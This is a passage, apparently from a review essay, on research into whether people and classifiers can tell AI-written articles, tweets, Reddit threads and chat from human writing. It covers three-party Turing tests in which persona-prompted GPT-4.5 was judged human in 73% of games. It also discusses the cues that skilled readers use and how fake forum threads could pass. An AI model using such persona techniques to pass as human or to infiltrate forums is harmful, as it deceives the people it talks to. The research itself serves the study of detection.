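One member, Annotator 3, caught nearly all the articles by GPT-4o and Claude, but only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of those it wrote to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. This reader had made the mistake Jakesch and colleagues described, taking contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. Another member, who had no experience with Claude, relied on a mental list of words that chatbots overuse and wrongly accused 30% of the human authors in the Claude batch of using AI.

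The experienced panel mentioned vocabulary in more than half of their explanations, sentence structure in about a third, and grammar and originality in about a quarter each. The inexperienced readers had also mentioned vocabulary, but they distrusted any fancy word, while the panel knew which words chatbots overuse. The panel also knew that machines write more grammatically than people, while the inexperienced readers expected the opposite. One panel member had learned to watch for names, and about 63% of GPT-4o's articles contained someone named Emily or Sarah.

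Knowing the subject doesn't seem to be enough to recognize AI writing. *Confidence without consensus?*, a 2026 study, had urologists judge whether abstracts from their own field were written by AI, and they were right 49.3% of the time. The task depended on judging prose rather than knowing medicine, and a similar problem may explain why extremism specialists barely beat guessing with GPT-3's imitations.

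In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and colleagues gave 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o. Participants began with misconceptions, such as about how rigid AI style would be, but explicit feedback made them more accurate and better at judging their own ability. Feedback had not helped the people judging freelancers' profiles in 2022. The paired format is easier, which may be part of the reason. I suspect the model matters more, because readers can learn to recognize an assistant's strong house style much more easily than the output of a model fine-tuned on the profiles it imitates.

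### From articles to comments

Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts, and their result might not hold for them. The machine's reply to the cast-iron post is 25 words long. It has no quotations that could sound alike, no closing paragraph that could turn uplifting, and little room to repeat a favourite word.

A chatbot's tidy grammar doesn't stand out next to newspaper prose, which goes through editors, but it might next to forum comments. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), by Wang, Xing and colleagues, has a table of earlier work, and one study in it, by Chein and others, points this way. The same 203 people were right 57% of the time on news by GPT-3.5-turbo and 78% of the time on social media comments by the same model.

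That advantage seems to depend on the model writing like an assistant. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) had 250 people judge single tweets on subjects such as Brexit and abortion. Participants were right 61.2% of the time when the machine tweets came from ordinary GPT-4o, and 53.9% when they came from a copy fine-tuned on real tweets. Ordinary GPT-4o wrote longer tweets than people do and used far more emojis, and fine-tuning nearly eliminated both differences.

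Dawkins and colleagues call the fine-tuned tweets "essentially undetectable". Readers' accuracy was 53.9%, which is probably a little above chance given that they made 3,360 judgements, so they may have noticed some difference between the AI and human tweets. That difference would be of little use to anyone reading one tweet.

Experienced readers don't always succeed with short texts either. Wang and colleagues recruited 19 native speakers of nine languages who worked or studied in language technology, and reported an average accuracy of 87.6%. Most of their tests were paired, which makes that figure higher than it would be for single texts. In the one test that used single tweets, a student judged 900 in Arabic dialects and was right 50.1% of the time. The student labelled 81% of the human-written tweets in Gulf dialect as human, but also 71% of the machine-written ones.

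One student is a small sample, and dialect is a separate difficulty. The obvious next experiment is to give readers like Russell's five a few hundred English forum replies, some written by an ordinary assistant and some by a fine-tuned model. I suspect they would do well on the assistant's replies and lose most of their advantage on the fine-tuned model's.

### The newest surveys and reviews

In recent large surveys, the average reader still scores at or near chance. In *TURING* (2026), Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues collected judgements from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres. Accuracy was around 59% and varied with genre, model and reader. Practice during the task made almost no difference.

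*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports 2,318 judgements of news by 1,054 people, who rated human and machine texts almost identically. This is better evidence than most null results because the figures are consistent with only a very small true difference, at most about an eighth of a standard deviation.

Readers in the same study who said they were more familiar with fake news were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.35. If accuracy rises with familiarity but the average is at chance, the least familiar readers probably did worse than chance. Average accuracy can look like guessing even when some readers are skilled and others follow bad rules.

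The meta-analysis *As good as chance*, which covers research up to October 2024, pooled 15 results on text and found an average accuracy of 52%, with an interval of 37% to 66%. That range is consistent both with readers who can't tell at all and with readers who are right two times in three. The journal version of the Czech study, *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, describes the existing experiments as incomparable in almost every respect, including genre, language, model and participants, so an average across them doesn't apply to any particular reader or text.

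*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 without pooling their results. Of 24 results on text, only two were clearly above chance. This was a strict test, because Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of readers and ignored how many texts they had judged. In one study, two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy course identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but with a sample size of two, even a perfect score can't count as clearly above 50%. The method is reasonable for estimating how well the public would do, but it is bound to miss a small number of very good readers.

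### What "humans cannot tell" means

The claim that AI-written persuasion passes as human writing usually rests on the average score of untrained people who each read a few short texts. It has held up fairly well as a description of that average, at least for models up to about GPT-4o. But some people may still be able to tell the difference. Even if everyone else is guessing, a reader who is right 91% of the time shows that AI-written and human-written articles differ a great deal, with a total variation distance of at least 0.82.

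Most surveys showed each person too few texts to identify a reader skilled at spotting AI writing. Clark and colleagues showed each person five, and someone who guesses gets all five right about once in 32 attempts. Among their 390 judges of GPT-3, guessing would have produced about 12 perfect scores, and an expert's score would have looked the same. Identifying skilled readers takes dozens of texts per person, as in Russell's study.

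A few experts would barely raise a group's average accuracy. If one reader in 20 is right 91% of the time and the rest guess, the group's accuracy is 52%, the same as in the meta-analysis. A survey with 1,000 judgements would probably be too small to distinguish that from 50%.

Unlike forums, surveys also warn readers that a text might be AI-written. Ramos's review includes a small study of live conversation in which participants correctly identified their partner 85% of the time if the researchers had mentioned that it might be a chatbot, and 52% of the time otherwise. Even skilled readers may not notice AI writing unless they have some reason to look for it.

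A few good judges may not protect a forum. Suppose 100 people, five of them experienced, read a reply and each decide whether a person or a machine wrote it. About 52 will think a machine wrote it if one did, and about 48 will think so even if a person did. The five experienced readers are nearly always right, but everyone else would have to know which five to listen to, and confidence is a poor guide. Russell's inexperienced readers rated their certainty at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the experts.

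## The three-party Turing test

A machine ought to be easier to catch in a live conversation than in a finished article or comment, because people can ask it follow-up questions or say something absurd. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who worked together as cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have tested this repeatedly since 2023. In their latest experiments, the best machine seemed human more often than real people did.

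### From one witness to two

In the early tests, each interrogator chatted with one hidden *witness*, either a person or a machine, and then said which it was. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran this game on a public website. Interrogators judged GPT-4 with its best prompt to be human in 49.7% of games, and real people to be human in 66%. In a controlled experiment with 500 participants in 2024, the rates were 54% for GPT-4, 67% for people, and 22% for ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

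Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4 as passing because judges took it for human 54% of the time, which was not significantly different from 50%, even though they took real people for human significantly more often. But in a test with one witness, the model's score should be compared with real people's score rather than with 50%.

A three-party test removes this problem by pairing the machine with a person. The interrogator talks to both at the same time and has to pick the person, so choosing the machine also means rejecting a real human.

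### The experiment

Jones and Bergen first reported a three-party test in a 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, appeared in *PNAS* in May 2026 and added a longer replication.

The participants were 126 UCSD undergraduates, who took part for course credit, and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one connected to another participant and one to an AI system. The interrogator wrote first in each window and then took turns with the witness, using at most 300 characters per message. Software delayed the AI's messages according to their length, so that speed alone would not identify it. After five minutes at most,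 the interrogator chose the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played with and without a *persona prompt*, an instruction that gives a model a human character and manner of speaking. ELIZA and GPT-4o, which had no persona, served as baselines. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the AI as the human:

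| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMa, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| LLaMa, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

Interrogators' carelessness only partly explains why they picked ELIZA as the human 23% of the time. Some picked it because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to, and one doubted that an AI would be so rude.

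### Above and below 50%

Interrogators failed to identify GPT-4.5 with its persona, but they weren't guessing at random. They judged it to be the human 73% of the time, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.26 between its conversations and those of the people it played against. GPT-4.5 was therefore distinguishable from those people, even though it deceived its judges.

Jones and Bergen explain the result by arguing that interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and AI systems behave. A machine can fit an interrogator's idea of a person better than a real person does. Some people would beat others in a contest to seem human, so a machine that wins most of its games may resemble an unusually convincing person. The human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to play the same character.

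LLaMa's 56% is an average of 45% among undergraduates and 65% on Prolific, a gap that is probably too large to be chance, so the overall figure may look closer to a true match than it is. The undergraduates' 95% interval runs from about 36% to 55%, so they may have been guessing or picking the human nearly two times in three. ELIZA's low score shows that the experiment could detect a large difference between human and machine, but not that it could detect a small one.

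The undergraduates may have done better because they shared a campus with their human witnesses and could ask about the latest slang or where to get lunch. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a three-party test in Finland and asks whether the same model would pass "in other social worlds".

### What the persona prompt changed

The persona was a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Even without the persona, the models were told that they were taking part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. They were also given recent news and the background that human participants would share. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 scored 37 points lower and LLaMa 18 points lower, and GPT-4.5 did not significantly outperform ELIZA in either group of participants.

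The prompt did not alter the model's weights, so GPT-4.5 could already write convincing chat, but telling it to seem human was not enough to bring that ability out. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models are better at appearing human than at working out what that requires. Their training as assistants probably contributes to this gap, because it rewards the polite, complete answers that people associate with AI.

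A test of a model's default behaviour can therefore badly underestimate what the model can do. For example, GPT-4o scored 21% by default, but interrogators judged it human 77% of the time in a two-party test where it had a persona.

Jones and Bergen say that the need for a prompt does not undermine the claim that these models pass, because every AI system needs instructions of some kind and fine-tuning could build the persona in. That seems right if the concern is deception, since an impersonator needs to find a good prompt only once. But the 73% came from a strong combination of model and prompt, not a typical one, because Jones and Bergen chose their witnesses after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. Personas do not work everywhere either, since persona descriptions did not help models that were writing social media replies.

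They also argue, less convincingly, that a machine can't win through superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. But if interrogators judge by slang and spelling, a machine with the right slang will beat a real person who types carefully.

### What interrogators asked and relied on

Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess and arithmetic. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%), and many reported only a gut feeling.

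The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre or tried a *jailbreak*, an instruction meant to make a model abandon its assigned role. Few people did either, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway. Verdicts also tended to be right when the interrogator judged a witness human because the witness didn't know something, so a model has to leave out much of the information it could give if it is to pass as human.

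Questions that help interrogators identify a model may stop working as models change. When interrogators asked about human experiences in the 2024 two-party test, they were right 75% of the time. In the three-party test, such questions were among the least effective. The comparison is loose because the tests had different designs, but models are trained on a great deal of writing about experiences such as falling in love, which may help them answer.

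Interrogators who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better at the three-party test. Russell and colleagues did find near-perfect readers, but those readers regularly used chatbots for writing and were judging whole articles, many of them in an assistant's usual style. Ordinary chatbot use prepares people much less well, and a persona hides some of the habits that an experienced reader would look for.

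### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 Prolific participants and made every conversation last the full 15 minutes. The median conversation with each witness had 22 messages. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they replaced it with GPT-5, using the same persona prompt. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of 150 games, LLaMa in 56% of 151 and ELIZA in 17% of 95. GPT-5's result was marginally above chance after a statistical correction.

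The extra time may not explain the drop from GPT-4.5's score, because the model also changed. LLaMa gives a fairer comparison. Prolific participants picked it as the human in 65% of the five-minute games and 56% of the longer ones, a fall that could be due to chance. ELIZA's score fell by a similar amount, so more time may help a little. But even with 15 minutes, interrogators did no better than chance at identifying either language model.

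### People who only read the conversation

On a forum, far more people read an exchange than take part in it. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) tested such readers with a *displaced* Turing test, in which people judge transcripts of someone else's interrogation. The study used 500 transcripts from the 2023 website. The original interrogators had been right 64.8% of the time, but the readers were right 48.6% of the time. Readers judged the best GPT-4 witness human 78% of the time, compared with 58% for real people.

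This made asking the questions look like a great advantage, but the interrogators had come from social media and the readers were undergraduates. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) drew both groups from the same student population, and most of the gap disappeared. Live interrogators were right 64% of the time and readers 60%, not a significant difference. One possible reason is that interrogators don't know which questions would expose a machine, so being able to ask questions helps them little.

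The persona also affected onlookers' judgments. With its best persona, GPT-4o seemed human to these readers 84% of the time, more often than real people did (73%). With a minimal prompt, it seemed human only 30% of the time.

### Language models as judges

In an *inverted* Turing test, a model acts as the judge. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 judged only 36.4% of the transcripts correctly, well below chance, because it tended to mistake people for machines and GPT-4 witnesses for people. In 2025, GPT-4o was correct 49% of the time, but it classified 81% of all witnesses as human.

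Newer models are much better judges. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, took 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's three-party games and asked models to pick the conversation with the human witness. GPT-4 was right about 48% of the pairs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did far better:

| Judge | All pairs | AI had no persona | AI had a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
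| Human interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |

The persona that fooled people also removed most of these models' advantage over guessing. It made little difference to GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in text, which judged about 89% of the pairs correctly. But GPTZero caught ELIZA only 59% of the time, presumably because ELIZA's canned replies look nothing like a language model's output. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 caught it every time, presumably because those replies make little sense as conversation.

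GPTZero's 89% accuracy in a paired test implies a total variation distance of at least 0.54 between the machines' messages and the people's. The messages therefore differed substantially, even though the interrogators could not use the difference. The original experiment shows that the persona-prompted models passed with human judges, but not that they were indistinguishable from humans in any stronger sense.

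The benchmark probably overstates how well the automated judges perform. The judges are newer than the models used as witnesses and may have been trained on those models' output. The transcripts also come from interrogations, where suspicious questions may draw out more evidence than an ordinary chat would.

### The strict test that GPT-4-Turbo failed

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, got almost the opposite result from Jones and Bergen. They objected that earlier experiments departed from Turing's rules, particularly by limiting games to five minutes. Jones and Bergen treat five minutes as the length Turing suggested, but, as *Who are you?* (2026) also points out, that figure comes from his forecast, not his criterion.

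Temtsin and colleagues ran the test at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Each interrogator sat in a room with two laptops, one connected to a person and one to GPT-4-Turbo, and talked for as long as they liked. The researchers also ran the original game, with a man and a woman, to measure the error rate that Turing had set as the standard. They analysed 37 games of each kind. Interrogators correctly identified the man and woman in 16 games (43%) and the computer in 36 (97%). Even with so few games, their true accuracy against this version of GPT-4-Turbo is very unlikely to be below about 85%.

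This is a serious objection, and more than one result supports it. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that three-party tests of older language models found detection rates above 90%. The question is which difference between the experiments explains the gap.

Game length probably explains little of the difference. The computer games lasted about 14 minutes on average, close to the length of those in Jones and Bergen's replication, in which interrogators did no better than chance. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant effect of duration on accuracy, but this is weak evidence either way, because there was only one mistake in the computer games and so accuracy barely varied.

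The prompt is a more likely cause. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to play a local student but to answer in formal language, which is nearly the opposite of the persona that worked for Jones and Bergen. They also told it to pause before answering, which a language model can't do by itself. Unless their software added the delay, instant replies may have revealed which participant was the machine.

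The model and the judges also matter. GPT-4-Turbo is older than both LLaMa-3.1-405B and GPT-4.5. The New Zealand interrogators came from the same university as the human contestants, which may have helped them. The UCSD undergraduates may have had the same advantage, yet they still chose GPT-4.5 over their fellow students in 69% of games.

Turing's own standard doesn't support the objection. Interrogators in New Zealand were wrong about the man and woman 57% of the time. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were wrong about GPT-4.5 73% of the time and about LLaMa 56% of the time, so GPT-4.5 would exceed the New Zealand rate and LLaMa would roughly match it, though the participants were different. The strict test is good evidence that a capable model can fail badly with the wrong instructions, but poor evidence that a newer model with a better persona would fail too. Running the New Zealand procedure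 with Jones and Bergen's prompt would be a much better way to find out.

### Conversations in groups

Forum discussions usually involve more than two people. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 AI agents into random groups of four for three-minute chats. Each person and agent then named the members they thought were human. The people were 72% accurate and the agents 47%.

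The 72% is less impressive than it looks. Di Maio and colleagues define a correct answer as naming all the humans in the room and nobody else, but their other figures fit better if accuracy counts each member separately. Only half of the members people named as human were human. On that reading, people wrongly named one AI agent for every human they correctly named, so the AI agents they wrongly named plus the humans they missed equal the total number of humans they judged. Someone who called every member an AI would make the same number of mistakes and also score 72%.

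People could tell the humans from the AI agents to some extent. They judged 66% of the humans to be human but, by the same calculation, only about 25% of the agents. The agents ran on small open models and did not blend in very well. People averaged 5.3 words per message, while the agents wrote more than three times as much and made about half as many spelling mistakes. A larger model with a carefully chosen persona might do much better in a group.

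### Seeming human and changing minds

The witnesses in these conversations only had to seem human, not persuade anyone of a position, and the interrogators knew they might be talking to a machine. In their 2024 paper, Jones and Bergen argued that this suspicion makes their results a lower bound on deception in everyday life. That is plausible for casual chat between strangers, where few people would think to try a jailbreak. It is less clear for a political argument, in which a model has to make claims and defend them.

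The behaviour that helps a model pass as human could make it less persuasive. Interrogators tended to associate slang, mistakes and gaps in knowledge with people. In the debates that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, AI systems seemed to persuade largely by making many checkable claims. A model playing a laid-back young person can't easily cite a dozen statistics without breaking character.

A three-party test could measure this trade-off directly. Both witnesses would argue for the same policy, and the interrogator would report their view before and after the conversation, then pick which witness is human. A second group of interrogators, who received no warning about AI, would show how much the warning changes either result.

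## Real and generated Reddit conversations side by side

Reddit is a discussion site made up of communities called subreddits, where a post usually has a thread of several users replying to it and to each other. A convincing fake thread needs good replies that sound like they were written by different people. Since 2022, researchers have tested generated threads by showing readers a real thread next to a generated one and asking which is real. They don't ask whether either thread changed the readers' minds.

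### The Collective Turing Test

Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, matched real and generated threads closely. They chose 16 Reddit posts on eight subjects, such as food, relationships and sport. They looked for discussions from December 2023, which GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B were unlikely to have seen in training. For each post, they had a model replace each of the first 20 comments with a new one of about the same length. A fresh copy of the model wrote each comment after reading the post and the generated comments so far. The usernames, profile pictures and order of who replied to whom stayed the same.

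In this paired reply-continuation test, readers saw the post with both threads, knew that an AI had written one of them, and tried to pick the human one. Each pair showed the first 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16 comments. The models wrote their threads in December 2024, and readers recruited through Prolific judged the pairs in May 2025. A technical fault removed the two posts about movies, and some readers were excluded for failing attention checks, which left 203 readers and 1,205 judgements.

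Readers picked the human thread 61% of the time. They were right in 66% of the pairs with GPT-4o and 56% of those with Llama, a significant difference. Bouleimen and colleagues had expected Llama to be more convincing, because its training text reportedly includes a lot of forum discussion, while GPT-4o is tuned to be a commercial assistant. The experiment does not show why Llama was harder to spot.

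Close matching makes the comparison fair, but it also helps the models. Real threads mix long stories with three-word jokes, and some comments start an argument while others get no reply. The generated threads copied these lengths and reply patterns from the real ones, so the experiment tests how well a model can fill in a human outline. Someone running a group of invented users would have to produce the outline too.

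### Is 39% a pass?

Readers mistook the generated thread for the real one 39% of the time. Guessing in a paired test would produce an error rate of 50%, and a rough 95% interval for the readers' accuracy runs from 58% to 64%, so they could tell the threads apart to some extent. Bouleimen and colleagues compare the 39% with the lower 30% threshold traditionally associated with passing the Turing test, but that figure comes from Turing's forecast and isn't the benchmark for a paired test.

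Llama's result is closer to a pass. Readers were right 56% of the time, with an interval of roughly 52% to 60% if Llama accounted for about half of the judgements. They probably noticed something, since the whole interval is above 50%, and it extends too far to show that their accuracy was within five points of chance. But a reader who is right 56% of the time can barely tell whether a particular thread is real.

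### Longer threads

Longer threads ought to be easier to judge, since they give a reader more chances to notice something odd. When Bouleimen and colleagues looked for a steady increase in accuracy with length, they found no significant effect. When they treated each length separately, only the eight-comment threads were significantly easier than single comments. Their second analysis implies these accuracies for a typical reader:

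| Comments shown | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 49% |
| 2 | 67% | 57% |
| 4 | 65% | 54% |
| 6 | 69% | 58% |
| 8 | 75% | 66% |
| 16 | 66% | 55% |

The two columns rise and fall together because the analysis assumes that length has the same effect for both models. Each length received only about 200 judgements, so each figure could easily be off by seven points or more. Bouleimen and colleagues write that readers approached chance at 16 comments, but by their estimates this is true only for Llama.

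A 16-comment thread began with the same eight comments as the shorter version, so it contained at least as much evidence, and a reader could have done just as well by ignoring the rest. If the drop after eight comments is real, readers either lost concentration or were misled by something in the later comments.

Real and generated conversations differ over long stretches. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) compared 2,000 Reddit threads with conversations between language models, measuring how far each message had moved in meaning from the first one. By message 92, the average distance was 0.75 on Reddit and 0.46 in the model conversations. The gap was even larger at the second message, where the distances were 0.69 and 0.28. A reader who knew that models stay close to the opening message might therefore not need a long thread to recognize a generated conversation,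 though models told to imitate Reddit users may move further from it.

### What accurate readers noticed

After the test, readers explained how they had recognised the AI threads. Bouleimen and colleagues sorted the answers from 58 people who had been right at least 80% of the time. Style came up in 82.5% of the answers, content in 49.1% and visible format in 17.5%. The most common specific cues were:

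| Cue | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Formal, over-polished or robotic writing | 49.1% |
| Too few typos or too little slang | 21.1% |
| Too much agreement, or no personality | 19.3% |
| Too much explanation | 15.8% |
| Excessive politeness | 14.0% |
| Repetitive language | 14.0% |
| Length of the comments | 14.0% |
| No sarcasm, irony or humour | 12.3% |

These figures come from the study's table. The study's body text gives 49.1% for tone and 21.1% for formality, apparently because someone misread the table by one row.

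The complaint about length is odd, because the models had been told to match the length of the human comments. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that the generated comments conveyed less in the same number of words and so felt longer. The models had also been told not to agree openly with other users, but readers still noticed too much agreement. Unlike a stiff phrase, this is hard to see in a single comment, because a reply like "same here" looks strange only when something like six users in a row write it.

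The 58 readers who scored at least 80% may not have been especially skilled. Each reader judged only about six pairs, so they needed to get just five or six right. If all 203 readers had the same 61% chance on every pair, about 51 of them would have done that well by luck. The 58 readers' answers are therefore better evidence of what readers in general think marks a text as generated than of what experts know. Jakesch and colleagues checked how often each cue appeared in real and generated online profiles, but nobody did this for the Reddit threads.

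Some cues may also depend on the model. *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (2026) used Google's Gemini to imitate comments on r/Science, a subreddit about research. Gemini's comments tended to be angrier and less joyful than the originals. A reader who expected a machine to be polite could easily have mistaken Gemini's comments for human writing.

### Genuine threads and paid imitations

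In an earlier experiment, *Social Simulacra*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to fill a subreddit with invented users so that designers could see what might go wrong before opening a new community. To check whether the conversations were realistic, they recreated 50 subreddits that had opened after GPT-3's release. They gave the program each community's purpose and rules, and it gave the invented users short personal descriptions.

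Readers browsed the real subreddit first, then saw one real and one imitation conversation and picked the real one. Fifty people judged each type of imitation, with 100 pairs per person:

| Imitation | Mistaken for the real conversation |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, full method | 41% |
| GPT-3, no personal descriptions | 34% |
| Paid workers | 32% |
| GPT-3, no community description | 21% |

GPT-3 with the full method did not quite pass. Readers differed from one another by about ten points, so the average of 41% is accurate to within roughly three points and clearly below 50%.

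Park and colleagues took their real conversations from the subreddits. Paid workers, like GPT-3, wrote imitations, adding posts and comments to a shared document as though they were on Reddit. Bouleimen and colleagues nevertheless describe this experiment as a comparison between GPT-3 and comments by paid workers, and present their own as the first to use real Reddit conversations.

Those workers' conversations show why the human side of a test has to be genuine. Readers picked the real conversation over the workers' 68% of the time, although people had written both. They were probably noticing that the workers had no stake in the community and no history with each other. If a researcher had used the workers' conversations as the human standard, GPT-3 would have had a much lower standard to meet and might well have exceeded it.

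A reader who rejects a generated thread hasn't necessarily recognised it as AI writing. The thread may just imitate the community poorly, as one written by a human stranger would. The difference hardly matters to someone trying to infiltrate a forum, since regulars can ignore a dull outsider, whether human or AI.

In the 2022 study, GPT-3, released in 2020, fooled readers 41% of the time, surprisingly close to the 39% for the two models from 2024. Park and colleagues used a base model, which had no assistant training to suppress, and gave it personal descriptions to work from. The tests differ too much to conclude that four years of progress made no difference, but they give little sign that better general models automatically produce more convincing threads.

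### Bots on a Mastodon server

In *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) had people talk with bots instead of reading finished threads. The researchers, at the University of Notre Dame, set up a server running Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. They added 30 bots by having GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude 2 each play the same ten characters. Students joined the bots to discuss political news in three rounds of four days each. The students knew that some accounts were bots but not how many, and after each round they marked the ones they suspected. In all, 26 students completed 36 surveys.

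The students were right about 42% of the accounts. Coin flips would average 50%, but the students' score also depended on how often they answered "bot", because bots outnumbered people. Each student judged half of the bots and half of the human accounts, or about 15 bots and 6 people on average. Marking every account as a bot would have scored about 71%, and marking none would have scored 29%.

The students were reluctant to call anyone a bot. The study's error rates imply that they judged about 77% of the bots and about 90% of the real people to be human. So the bots were usually convincing but not indistinguishable from people, and the students' low accuracy mostly reflects how many bots there were.

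How easily students detected a bot depended more on its character than on its model. On a score that combines how often students caught a bot with how often their suspicions were right, the three models were within about five points of each other, while the characters ranged from 13% to 59%. Students said they had looked for rigid, repetitive replies, perfect grammar, and too many emojis and hashtags.

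This experiment also lacked a control in which people spoke as themselves. Each student played an assigned character from the same description a bot would receive. An undergraduate pretending to be a middle-aged baseball fan from Pennsylvania may sound less authentic than the same undergraduate talking normally, which would make the bots harder to pick out.

In a follow-up, *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) showed 1,095 people two of the Mastodon threads, each with an opening post and its first five replies. These readers couldn't question anyone, and they too were right 42% of the time. The match is probably a coincidence, because they made a different mix of mistakes. Bots had written 2,566 of the 3,025 responses in the original experiment, so accuracy again depended heavily on how readily people suspected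 a bot.

Fifty-four readers judged all five replies correctly in one of their two threads, and two readers did so in both. If every reader had flipped a coin for each reply, about 66 would have got all five right in one thread, and one would have done so in both.

### Newer models

Two studies from June 2026 tested newer models in similar ways. For *ThreadBench*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,817 real Reddit threads and measured them in 12 ways, including repeated wording, personal stories, disagreement and reply depth. A method of generating threads passes a measure if two statistical tests find no significant difference between 150 of its threads and 150 real ones.

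Two existing methods, OASIS and SynthPAI, never passed more than two of the 12 measures on any subject, even with newer models. Yu and colleagues' own method, ThreadPDG, did better with newer models. It passed only 2 to 5 measures with the older GPT-4o-mini, but 8 to 11 with GPT-5.4-mini and 7 to 12 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

ThreadPDG had two advantages that a bot on a live forum wouldn't have. It read the complete real thread before planning its imitation. It also used the benchmark's own measures to choose and combine the best parts of up to three drafts. With a single draft, GPT-5.4-mini passed only 4 to 7 measures.

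Yu and colleagues then showed 436 people a total of 240 pairs, each with a real and a generated thread on the same post. The majority of readers failed to identify the real thread in 78.7% of the pairs with ThreadPDG, 61.1% with OASIS and 58.7% with SynthPAI. Readers could also answer that they couldn't distinguish the threads, so someone choosing an answer at random would find the real thread a third of the time rather than half. This makes the figures hard to compare with the much lower 39% in the Collective Turing Test.

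ThreadPDG's threads were harder to spot than those from the other methods, as the measurements would suggest. But OASIS failed nearly every measurement, and the majority of readers still didn't spot its threads in most pairs. Readers missed large statistical differences, which is consistent with the 70–80% accuracy that classifiers reach on generated social media replies.

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed readers a Reddit user's earlier comments and two possible replies to a thread, one written by the user and one generated by a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Readers had to choose the one they thought the user had written. When the model had been fine-tuned on real replies, they chose its version 41% of the time. This rose to 50% after further training that rewarded the model when another AI had trouble telling its replies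 from the user's.

The 95% interval for that result runs from about 45% to 55%, making it the strongest evidence of passing in any of these Reddit tests. But it applies only to single replies, and the researchers warn that readers found the Reddit task hard. Readers spent about one and a half times as long per word on it as on a similar test with chatbot conversations.

Human readers did not evaluate replies from GPT-5, a much larger model. An AI judge rated its replies as only slightly more human than those of Qwen3-8B before any of this training, and the researchers found them wordy, full of hedges and typical of an AI assistant.

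## The computational Turing test of social media replies

Social scientists increasingly use language models as stand-ins for people in simulations, and most of them check the realism only by asking readers whether the text sounds human. A reader who sees a single forum reply has very little evidence about who wrote it, while a program can first study thousands of replies by the same model and learn which habits distinguish it from people. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) used such a program to measure how closely language models imitate people on social media.

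### How the test works

Pagan and colleagues started with real replies from X, Bluesky and the Reddit forum r/politics. They used 20 replies from each of 250 people on X, 492 people on Reddit and 59 "users" on Bluesky. The Bluesky "users" are clusters of accounts, because the Bluesky source had already merged similar accounts.

For each real reply, a model received the message the user had answered and wrote a one-sentence reply that the user might have given. In the standard setup, the prompt also included a description of the user's interests and manner, written by GPT-4o from the user's other replies. All nine models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Eight had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 70B had 70 billion. Four of the nine were base models, and the other five had further training to follow instructions or to reason.

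To measure how detectable the replies were, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model that is good at sorting texts into categories, to tell a model's replies from an equal number of human ones. They then tested it on replies it had not seen. They did this three times for each result and averaged the accuracy.

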